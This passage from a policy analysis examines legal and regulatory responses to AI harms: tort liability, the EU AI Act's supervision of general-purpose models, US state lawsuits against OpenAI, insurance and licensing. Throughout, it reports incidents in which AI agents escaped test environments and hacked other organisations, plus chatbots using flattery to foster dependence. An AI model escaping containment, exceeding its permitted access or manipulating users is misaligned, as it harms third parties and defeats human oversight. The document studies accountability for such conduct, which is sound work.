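Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include the feedback that makes matters worse but omit the feedback that would slow the decline. People organise, protest and change their minds about technologies, and Jedlička expects serious social conflict long before a society slides quietly into catastrophe. arXiv is a small example of this resistance, though its submissions kept rising in the first month of the cap. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer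 that economic power could shape the politics and culture people would have to work through. They argue well that disempowerment could happen without a defect, but less convincingly that it will happen. They also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

### Whether these are wrongs at all

Many of these effects may be best handled through taxation, labour law and competition policy, without anyone paying damages. The argument is strongest for effects on jobs, which resemble losses from ordinary competition. If a new bakery takes an old one's customers by selling better bread, the old bakery has no legal claim, however large and well documented its loss.

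Liability would count the losses from AI but not the gains. Suppose a chatbot replaces 10,000 call-centre workers, who each lose €8,000 a year, and saves 20 million customers €5 each a year. The workers lose €80 million and the customers gain €100 million. A court that made the provider pay for the lost wages might stop a change that left society €20 million better off. A government can instead let the change happen, tax some of the gain and spend it on retraining and unemployment pay, without proving which worker lost her job to which model. A competition authority can likewise act against a developer that abuses a dominant market position, even if the developer's models work perfectly.

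By contrast, the depressed users' provider wronged 2,000 people if it knew about the defect and could have repaired it cheaply, although those people are hard to identify. If a victim could prove her loss and its cause beyond doubt, the depressed user should receive compensation, but the call-centre worker would have a claim on public support rather than on the chatbot's developer.

The politically slanted election assistant does poorly on this test because no single voter can prove a loss, yet society has good reason to object to it. Smuha draws on environmental law to propose compulsory impact assessments open to public comment, independent monitoring of AI's effects on society, and rights to information and access to the courts that don't depend on individual harm. The AI Act's rules on systemic risk may not be a substitute for these measures. Khutsishvili (2025) argues in *A False Confidence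 in the EU AI Act* that the rules treat such risk as a technical property of models and neglect the social conditions in which harm arises.

Regulators also need less proof than courts. Tortini's *Relative Risk of Two in Medical Malpractice Cases* (2014) quotes the American judge Jack Weinstein, who wrote that an agency may restrict a toxic substance even if the probability of a causal link is very low, whereas a claimant in court must show that the probability is above 50%. An agency with similar powers over AI could order the provider to repair the assistant without knowing which 2,000 users it had made ill.

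## Liability that does not depend on a defect

A developer may have to pay for harm even if nobody can show that its model was defective. A court can hold the developer liable for acting carelessly or, where an activity is dangerous enough, without any fault. A state can also sue when no individual has a good claim.

### Careless development and testing

Negligence concerns what a company did, not whether its model was a defective product, so it can cover accidents during development, such as the Hugging Face breach.

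American courts sometimes describe reasonable care with a formula from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Here *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of an accident without it, and *L* is the loss if the accident happens. Suppose a developer could seal a test environment for $200,000, and that without the seal there is a 2% chance of its agents escaping and doing $50 million of damage. The expected loss is $1 million, which is more than the seal costs, so a developer that leaves the environment unsealed is careless.

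The claimant has to persuade the court of how likely an accident was, which is hard for a new model because nobody has a record of past accidents. A developer can say it had no reason to expect the model to escape its test environment, though that defence is weak if earlier models had already done so.

Negligence also leaves the victims of careful developers without compensation. If the agents escape through a flaw that no reasonable engineer would have found, the developer owes nothing. Courts also tend to examine how carefully a company carried out an activity, rather than how much of it the company should have done. They would consider whether the test environment was sealed, but probably not whether a hundred tests a month would have been enough when the company ran a thousand.

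### The EU's withdrawn directive

To make negligence easier to prove, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have changed the rules on evidence but kept national rules on fault. Courts could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system and, if it refused, presumed that it had breached its duty of care. Once a claimant had proved such a breach, the court could also have presumed that the breach led to the AI system's output, if that was reasonably likely. The claimant would still have had to show that the output harmed her, and the company could have rebutted both presumptions.

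A woman whom a recruitment tool wrongly rejected has no claim under the Product Liability Directive, because discrimination is not among the types of damage it lists. The proposed AI Liability Directive had no such list. If her national law compensated that kind of loss, she could have asked for the tool's test records. If they showed that the provider had skipped a data check required by the AI Act, the court could have presumed that this led to her rejection. Companies seeking compensation could have used the same rules.

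The proposal would have helped less with general-purpose assistants. Courts could have ordered disclosure only for high-risk systems. For other systems, they could have presumed the causal link only if it was excessively difficult for the claimant to prove. The proposal also added no new kinds of compensable loss, so the contented translator would still have had no claim.

The Commission withdrew the proposed directive in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the withdrawal to the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela gave the European Parliament a different reason on 22 October 2026. He said the Commission had supported the directive, but national governments were reluctant and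 no agreement was in sight. He added that the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive already cover some aspects of liability.

Socialist and Green members want the AI Liability Directive back. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, says that fines under the Act may punish a company without compensating its victims. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, told Parliament, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." She wants a liability law that also covers testing and development. That would go beyond the rules for chargers, because the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover harm from a prototype that the manufacturer hasn't yet supplied or used commercially. The extension is justified because the Hugging Face breach happened during a test.

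Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, and that her opponents were demanding more regulation while European developers fell behind American and Chinese ones. Her concern about more regulation is fair, since national negligence law still applies without the directive, but the AI Act's high-risk rules don't apply yet, which weakens her point about the rulebook. The disagreement doesn't simply follow party lines. Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026) includes the German conservative Axel Voss among the members who see gaps in the law.

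### Abnormally dangerous activities

Someone who blasts rock with dynamite generally has to pay for the damage, however careful they were, because American law treats blasting as an abnormally dangerous activity. Under the *Restatement (Third)* volume on physical harm, an activity qualifies if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use.

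The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should hold developers strictly liable for harm caused by training and deploying some advanced AI systems. Claimants would then not have to prove carelessness, and developers would have a reason to consider how many risky tests to run as well as how carefully to run them.

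The argument for including AI is strongest if the activity is defined as training the most advanced models, which only a few companies do and which nobody knows how to make reliably safe. It is much weaker if the activity is defined as offering a chatbot, since chatbots are now common. Courts have also generally refused to apply the rule to handgun manufacturers, because the danger comes from what buyers do with the guns. AI developers could similarly argue that the danger comes from extortionists who use their models.

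Even if courts accepted Weil's argument, strict liability would cover only the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. If a lorry carrying dynamite knocks over a cyclist, ordinary negligence rules apply. A developer might therefore be strictly liable if its agent shut down a hospital's computers and patients died, but not if its assistant told a father the wrong dose of painkiller. The claimant would still have to prove causation and physical harm, and Hugging Face's main loss was its employees' time, which is not physical harm.

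### Proposals on autonomous hacking

Some American proposals would instead create liability specifically for hacking by AI agents. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, the Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, summarised his view as "if you break it, you pay for it", which describes strict liability (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). But the bill he had announced the day before would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*). Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence because the company must have disregarded a serious risk that it knew about or that was obvious. A claimant could therefore fail under that standard and still win an ordinary negligence case.

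Hawley introduced the bill with the Democrat Chris Murphy. It covers civil and criminal liability for hacking incidents, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that supporters argue liability would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents. At the hearing, the law professor Paul Ohm went further and encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. He also warned that hacking laws may be of limited use because some require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders.

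Other Republicans at the hearing, including Rick Scott and Joni Ernst, stressed the need to stay ahead of China. That objection is stronger against Ohm's proposal than against Hawley's, because Hawley's recklessness rule would place little burden on a company that already takes ordinary care.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, Stanciuc reports, citing Politico. A framework limited to such attacks would suit that breach better than product liability does, but it would not help families who blame a chatbot's advice for a death.

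### A developer that cannot pay

Liability of any kind gives a company less incentive to prevent a disaster it could never pay for. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is:

1/1,000 × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year

The developer can't lose more than it has, so its expected payment is much smaller:

1/1,000 × $10 billion = $10 million a year

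Liability therefore supplies only 1% of the right incentive. This figure is the same however likely the disaster is, because the probability cancels out. If a safety measure cost $50 million a year and halved the risk, it would prevent $500 million of expected harm but reduce the developer's expected payment by only $5 million, so the developer would lose money by adopting it.

A company may also be unable to pay for much smaller harms. Character.AI, the companion app in *Garcia*, was once valued at more than $1 billion. It announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, after facing lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In early December, a buyer won its platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval, according to the company's statement, *Character.ai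 Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

Five awards the size of K.G.M.'s $6 million would use up almost the entire bid. In an American bankruptcy, secured lenders and the costs of the proceedings generally come first, and injured people typically share what remains with other creditors. Insurance may provide more money, and a claimant can also sue a richer defendant, as Megan Garcia did with Google. But a company's value can collapse while claims against it accumulate, so its value in a good year does not reliably predict what victims will receive.

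### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. If an AI system caused a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would order the developer to compensate the victim and pay punitive damages for the larger risk. For example, an agent might copy itself across a clinic's network and do $1 million of damage before engineers stopped it, but it could have spread to every hospital in the country.

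In the example of the $1 trillion harm, the developer's assets leave $990 million of expected harm a year uncovered. Suppose near misses are 100 times as common as catastrophes, so the developer has a 10% chance of one each year. To make up the difference, the punitive damages for each near miss would have to be:

$990 million / 0.1 = $9.9 billion

The developer could barely pay that. If near misses were ten times as common as catastrophes, the figure would be $99 billion, and the developer again could not pay. The method therefore works only for disasters that have many smaller precursors.

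American law is a serious obstacle to Weil's proposal. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would allow them without either. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. In the clinic's case, the punitive damages would be 9,900 times the compensation.

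A jury would also have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the right award for the same near miss would be $99 million instead of $9.9 billion. The experts on each side could probably defend either probability.

The threat of such an award could also make developers behave worse. A company that expects to pay billions for a near miss has a strong reason to conceal it. It might also focus on preventing small, visible accidents, which would reduce the risk of catastrophe only if catastrophes had the same causes. Weil's economic reasoning is sound, but these problems make it doubtful that juries could award the right amount.

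### Compulsory insurance and compensation funds

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance. If the developer in the example had to buy $100 billion of cover, victims of the catastrophe could collect $110 billion, still only 11% of their losses. But the premium would be at least $100 million a year, and the insurer could halve it if the developer halved the risk. The $50 million safety measure would then be worth buying, because it would save the developer about $55 million a year: $50 million in premiums and $5 million in its own expected payments.

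This works only if insurers can tell that the measure halves the risk and are willing to provide so much cover. Insurers worldwide pay roughly $100 billion for natural disasters in a typical recent year. Tran reports that major insurers are piloting policies for losses from chatbot errors, because such risks are easier to price when victims are identifiable and losses are measurable. For catastrophes such as a nuclear accident, private insurance may cover only part of the loss, and the state sometimes acts as the reinsurer of last resort.

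American nuclear operators also share losses. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each reactor's operator buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that, all the operators contribute. The insurance and contributions together provide about $16 billion. A similar pool for AI would have far fewer members. If five developers each promised $10 billion, the pool would cover 5% of a $1 trillion loss. But it would give each developer a reason to worry about its competitors' safety.

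A compensation fund can pay people without proof of fault or a defect, but if it charged every developer the same fee, careless developers would pay no more than careful ones. Protection would also be uneven across borders. Tran points out that a medical chatbot may combine an American company's model with a Southeast Asian firm's software, and that injured people in countries with weak insurance markets may have little access to compensation.

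### Lawsuits by states

Insurance and funds do not address harms for which no individual will sue. American state attorneys general can sue over these harms in the public interest.

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts, four of them under the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices. The other six are negligence, gross negligence, design defect, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Florida argues that ChatGPT is defective, but it can win on other counts without proving a defect.

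To prove deception, Florida must show that OpenAI's statements or omissions were likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to the consumer's detriment. It cites OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default". Florida doesn't have to identify a particular child harmed by the claim. It can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and the state says tens of thousands of Florida users are under 13. If a court counted one violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $200 million, though courts may count violations differently.

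Florida also alleges harms that individuals could hardly sue over, including lost critical-thinking skills. It cites a study that found errors in about 45% of chatbots' answers about world events. The state would need evidence that ChatGPT caused such harms, and existing trials provide little evidence about lasting loss of skill.

Public nuisance is an old claim for harm to the community as a whole, such as a factory that pollutes a river. A court can order the defendant to stop the harm and pay to repair it. Some courts worry that such claims would make manufacturers responsible for almost any social problem their products contribute to. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson because the state's nuisance law did not extend to making, marketing and selling prescription opioids.

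Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Their coordinated suits rely mainly on consumer protection law, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan). Arizona alleges that OpenAI made false statements about safety, concealed how features such as flattery foster dependence, and failed to check users' ages or test the product adequately. It also objects to unlicensed medical and legal advice, and to poorly secured tests from which agents hacked other companies. Arkansas adds claims of negligence, public nuisance and defective design. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa's petition cites lawsuits by parents whose children died.

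OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the allegations may all predate August, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers. The states reply that it is far from clear that the current version is any less dangerous.

States also have more bargaining power than an individual. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state, 3,000 times K.G.M.'s award, and promised stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. States can also press for information before they sue. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced that 15 states had demanded information from OpenAI within weeks of the Hugging Face breach.

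Attorneys general choose which consumer protection cases to bring, and voters care more about child safety than about delays in scientific publishing. Penalties may go to the state rather than to the people who were hurt. The law requires a deceptive or unfair business practice, so it offers little to call-centre workers who are replaced because an honest company's chatbot does their jobs well.

The eight states also want OpenAI to delete data, and are seeking injunctions that could halt its testing of advanced AI until it adopts specific safeguards. Such an injunction could prevent harm that damages could not repair. But the judge, who has no staff of engineers, would have to decide which safeguards were good enough and keep checking them as OpenAI changed its models.

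## Continuing supervision of model developers

A supervisor watches a company over time and can demand changes before anyone is hurt, without first finding a defect. Conformity assessment, by contrast, ends with a declaration about one system, and a lawsuit normally follows an injury.

Governments already supervise banks continuously. Supervisors examine a bank's loans, test whether it would survive a recession and can make it hold more capital, even if it has never missed a payment. Governments accept this intrusion because a bank's collapse harms many people who never dealt with it. The same reasoning applies to the developer of a model that could help someone shut down a power grid.

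In the EU, the AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose models under a separate part of the AI Act.

### Duties on every provider

According to the law firm Steptoe, the AI Office treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

The European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out four main duties for the provider of such a model. The provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give this to the AI Office on request. It must tell companies that build on the model enough about the model's abilities and limits for them to comply with the Act. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers that release a model openly under a free licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the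 model presents systemic risk.

None of this requires a provider to make its model safer. But the documentation lets a regulator find out later what the provider knew, and it lets a firm that builds a recruitment tool on the model learn where the model is weak.

### Which models present systemic risk

The Act imposes heavier duties on models with systemic risk. It defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and that significantly affects the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread widely through the products built on the models.

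This definition is much broader than the Product Liability Directive's list of losses. Harm to society as a whole qualifies, although no individual could claim compensation for it. However, a risk has to be specific to high-impact capabilities, which may exclude harms that weaker models can cause just as well. The flood of thin papers on arXiv could be one such harm, since a weaker model may be able to write a dull but correct paper.

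According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model enters the class if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act presumes high-impact capabilities if training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can make its decision on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The criteria in Springlex's *Annex XIII* (2024) include the model's size, training data and computation. They also include the number of users, so the Commission could designate a fairly ordinary model that a large part of the population relies on.

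The computing threshold will become less useful as training methods improve. Suppose developers need only a third as much computation each year to reach the same ability. A model that takes 10^25 operations today would take this many in two years:

10^25 / 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10^24

The model would then be just as capable but far below the threshold. The Act's preamble allows for this and calls for the Commission to adjust the threshold and add other measures of capability. Until then, the Commission can designate such models individually, but only if someone identifies them.

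### Deciding whether a risk is acceptable

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to test it with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release and use. It must report serious incidents and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from cyberattacks.

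The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives the details. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow the Code has to show the European Commission that it complies in some other way. Most relevant providers have signed, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

Under the Code, a provider repeatedly identifies risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable and reduces them. For example, a provider developing a model that is unusually good at programming might identify large-scale hacking as a risk, then analyse it by letting the model attack 50 simulated networks and working out how a criminal might use the model.

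The provider decides whether the risk is acceptable by comparing the results with levels it set beforehand. Suppose it decided that a model needs extra safeguards if it can break into 20% of such networks. The model breaks into 8 of the 50, or 16%. With only 50 tests, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 8% to 29%, so the true rate could easily be above 20%. The Code requires a safety margin for this reason, and a careful provider would add the safeguards even at 16%. It might block suspicious requests or limit access to verified security professionals, and then test the model again.

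Under the Code's central rule, quoted in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), providers may go on developing, releasing or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. The rule applies throughout the model's life. If users discover a way round the safeguards a year after release, the provider has to reconsider the risk even though the model hasn't changed. Such a discovery would not trigger a new conformity assessment.

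### The risks that every signatory must assess

The Code names four risks that providers have to assess for every model with systemic risk.

| Risk | What it covers | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Help with making or using such weapons | Misuse |
| Cyber offence | Help with large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example on infrastructure | Misuse |
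| Loss of control | People becoming unable to direct, change or shut down a model | Harmful acts by AI agents |
| Harmful manipulation | Strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do | Some loss of autonomy and some diffuse harm |

Providers must also look for other systemic risks. The Code's examples include risks to public mental health, economic security and democratic processes, and risks from concentration of power. But each provider decides whether any of these is a systemic risk of its own model. It must run the hacking tests, but it could conclude after a short review that emotional dependence on its chatbot is not a systemic risk.

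### Responsibility inside the company

A provider can run every test and still ignore the results. The families suing OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting allege a similar failure, in which managers overruled a safety team that wanted to alert the authorities.

Commitment 8 of the Code therefore covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from October, identifies four responsibilities that a provider must assign:

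- Risk oversight means checking, usually at board level, how the company manages systemic risk.
- Risk ownership means managing the risks directly, as the executive in charge of a model might do.
- Risk support and monitoring means helping the owners and keeping watch on them.
- Risk assurance means examining whether the whole arrangement works, as an internal auditor would.

If the person leading a product launch were also the only one monitoring its risks, she would have to report on her own decisions. Assigning the monitoring to someone else gives that person a reason to object.

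The company must give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. For example, a monitoring team that has to ask the product team for computing time may be unable to repeat a worrying test before the launch. The company must also promote a healthy risk culture, which is harder to verify than an organisation chart. The report compares the rules with good practice in other safety-critical industries and provides a checklist for assigning the four responsibilities.

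These rules suit harms that are hard to treat as product defects, because a supervisor does not have to prove that a risk has injured anyone before finding that nobody is monitoring it.

### What the AI Office can demand

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand information and access to a model, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). It can also have independent experts evaluate a model.

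According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can request that a provider comply with a neglected duty, reduce a systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, restrict a model's release, or take the model off the market. The AI Office can first open a "structured dialogue". If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter.

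Unlike the judge in the American states' lawsuits against OpenAI, the AI Office has technical staff who can examine a model and check whether the promised safeguards work.

For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. The maximum is €15 million only when turnover is below €500 million. A new developer with a dangerous model and little revenue would risk a fine of at most €15 million, which may be less than it spent on training. The power to remove its model from the market is probably a bigger threat to such a company.

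### The first investigations

The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks about compliance, which it has held with providers since 2025. It uses its formal powers if those talks are not enough.

Its first formal requests for information went to more than 30 providers, according to GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, described the requests sent to the most advanced providers. These concern security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that one question is whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

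OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. The proceedings could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

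### Whether the Act covers internal testing

Any proceedings will have to deal with Article 2(8) of the Act, which exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service. The definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research before release. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* concludes that such models are outside the Act's scope.

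Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, considers it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company put an agent into service when the agent escaped from a test, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He thinks the law's drafters never imagined this problem.

Other parts of the Act are hard to reconcile with a complete exemption. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, and a provider must tell the Commission once it knows it is building one of the most advanced models. The Code also covers a model's whole lifecycle. These rules can be consistent with the exemption if a provider that releases a model must be able to show that it managed the risks during development. But that reading would not cover a model that is never released.

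Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, examines a related case in which a company uses a model internally without releasing it. He argues that a company puts an AI system into service when it starts using the system for its own work in the EU, and that the model inside then counts as being on the market. On this reading, the exemption for testing ends when internal use begins. The Act's preamble limits this argument by excluding models used for purely internal processes, if those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

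A separate exemption covers models developed and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo interprets this exemption by analogy with EU chemicals law, which distinguishes controlled experiments using less than one tonne of a substance a year from work to develop a product or improve its production. By this analogy, a small model that researchers train to deceive in order to study deception would be exempt, but a commercial model that helps to build its own successor probably would not. Pistillo regards the analogy as a starting point and considers the wider question open.

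OpenAI could hardly say that it developed GPT-5.6 Sol solely for science, so its better defence is that it was testing the models before release. This defence would work for the unreleased model that took part in the breach, but it would be much weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol if that model was already on the EU market. The exemption for testing before release doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but that term refers to deliberate trials outside the laboratory, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to leave the laboratory.

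A Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could do so if a model escaped and affected the EU market. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

The Commission has good reason to want this power, since Hugging Face has customers in the EU. But its position is unsatisfactory, because the AI Office would gain authority over a test environment only after that environment had failed. If the EU wants the AI Office to prevent escapes, legislators should state clearly that the security and risk assessment duties apply to testing the most capable models.

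OpenAI and Anthropic may also dispute any fine because, although the duties already applied when the breaches happened, the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, after the breaches.

### How well supervision covers each harm

Supervision is strongest against severe misuse. Providers can test whether a model helps people make a weapon or break into a network, set a limit for that capability, and add safeguards when the model approaches the limit. The AI Office can then repeat the tests. This can happen before an attack, and without deciding whether a model that does exactly what an attacker wants is defective.

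Continuing supervision offers less protection against everyday crime than against large-scale attacks on infrastructure. The retired man whose photographs an extortionist wiped may benefit from safeguards that a provider adopts for larger attacks, but the AI Office can't award him compensation.

Apart from the dispute over testing, the rules suit escaping agents well because loss of control is on the mandatory list. This risk is harder to measure than hacking ability, because a model that stays within its limits in a hundred tests may still exceed them in unfamiliar circumstances.

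Supervision covers manipulation only partly. A provider would have to consider whether its model could be used to mislead millions of voters through personalised messages. The election assistant that very slightly favours one candidate is a more doubtful case. It affects a large population, but the bias may not be "strategic" if it is an accident of training. The case of the translator who hands his decisions to an assistant fits the definition even less, because nobody is trying to distort his beliefs.

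Supervision is least effective against slow social change. For hacking, a provider can set a limit, such as a model breaking into 20% of simulated networks. There is no accepted limit for how many people may lose a skill, how far a profession may shrink, or how dependent a government may become on AI companies. Without one, a provider can describe these risks at length without ever reaching a point where it has to act.

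Examining providers one at a time also misses harms that add up across them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many banks that looked safe individually had made similar investments, and regulators have since paid more attention to the financial system as a whole. If five providers' assistants each replaced a few clerks in every tax office, no single provider's risk report would describe the total effect. The Scientific Panel can warn the AI Office about such risks, and the European Commission lists emergent systemic risks among the panel members' areas of expertise. But the AI Office's powers apply to particular providers and models, and it could hardly order one provider to repair a change that all five assistants had caused by working well.

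### Evidence, staff and independence

Supervisors rely heavily on what providers tell them. The provider chooses most of the tests, runs them and writes the report, so it won't report a risk it never looked for. The Code generally requires outside evaluators as well, though a provider that can't find qualified ones may go ahead without them. The AI Office can also test a model itself and receive confidential reports from employees through a whistleblower tool. These checks improve on conformity assessment by the provider alone, but members of the Scientific Panel have warned that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny.

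The AI Office is also short of staff. The two units that do most of this work together have 71 people and expect about 40 more posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. They have 30 providers to supervise, so even if they did nothing else, there would be fewer than two and a half people for each provider now and fewer than four after the expansion. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Office can make better use of a small staff by concentrating on the few most capable models, but that leaves less time for a weaker model with a hundred million users.

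Another worry is regulatory capture, where a supervisor gradually adopts the views of the companies it supervises. The AI Office is vulnerable to this because it needs the companies' technical knowledge, prefers private talks, and may lose its best engineers to those companies. Confidentiality rules protect trade secrets but also make it harder for outsiders to see whether the Office has accepted a weak promise. There is no evidence so far that capture has happened, and the decision to reject the two companies' voluntary documents suggests it has not. Most of the Scientific Panel's members work in universities, and they must declare their interests. Publishing the reasons for closing a case, with trade secrets removed, would be a further safeguard.

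The standards are vague. International rules require banks to hold capital of at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets, and anyone with the accounts can check the figure. The Code instead lets each provider decide how much risk is acceptable. One provider might add safeguards when its model breaks into 20% of simulated networks, while a competitor waits until 60%, and both could call their limit appropriate. The AI Office sees both figures and can ask the second company to justify its choice. This flexibility is useful while the science is still developing, because a fixed limit could be out of date within a year. But it also makes it much easier for a company facing a fine to argue that it complied.

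Precise rules would also need timely enforcement. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 supervisory warnings outstanding. Its supervisors had found many of the problems but had not made the bank correct them in time. The AI Office could make the same mistake if it let its compliance talks continue indefinitely. It should set a deadline for each serious problem and use its formal powers when a provider misses it.

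## Licensing before release

The AI Act lets the provider of a powerful model decide for itself whether the risks are acceptable and release the model without waiting for the AI Office. A licensing law would instead require the provider to persuade a regulator that the model was safe enough before releasing it.

This shift in the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. The model that broke into 8 of 50 simulated networks was tested too few times to show whether its true success rate was above or below the 20% limit. If the regulator had to prove that the rate was above the limit, it would fail and the model would go on sale. Requiring the developer to prove that the rate was below the limit would keep the model in the laboratory until somebody ran more tests.

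An emergency power to stop dangerous models is weaker than a licence because the burden of justification stays with the government. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, included such a power. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could halt a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, but would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing.

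### Training compute as a trigger

A licensing law has to define which models need a licence, since no regulator could examine every model that a student or a small firm trains. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of existing state and international rules, finds that the rules use similar methods but differ on what to govern.

The simplest trigger for a licence requirement is the amount of computation used in training. The July version of FRONTIER covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Reaching that threshold would take about two months on 20,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, so it knows whether it will need a licence. The regulator can check the figure against records of chip use without having to agree with the developer about what the model can do.

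But computation becomes a poorer guide to danger as training methods improve and equally capable models need less of it. Regulators could lower the threshold to keep up, although the July version of FRONTIER authorised the government only to raise it. A lower threshold would also cover more harmless models. If developers learn to match this year's best model with a tenth of the computation, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would also cover every inefficiently trained model between those figures.

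### ESM3, a biology model outside the EU category

Specialised models such as ESM3, which is used to design proteins, cause a different problem. A scientist gives ESM3 part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and it predicts the rest. This can help with vaccines, but might also help someone design a biological weapon. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They describe their judgments as subjective, and cite other researchers who doubt that today's biological tools add much to the real danger.

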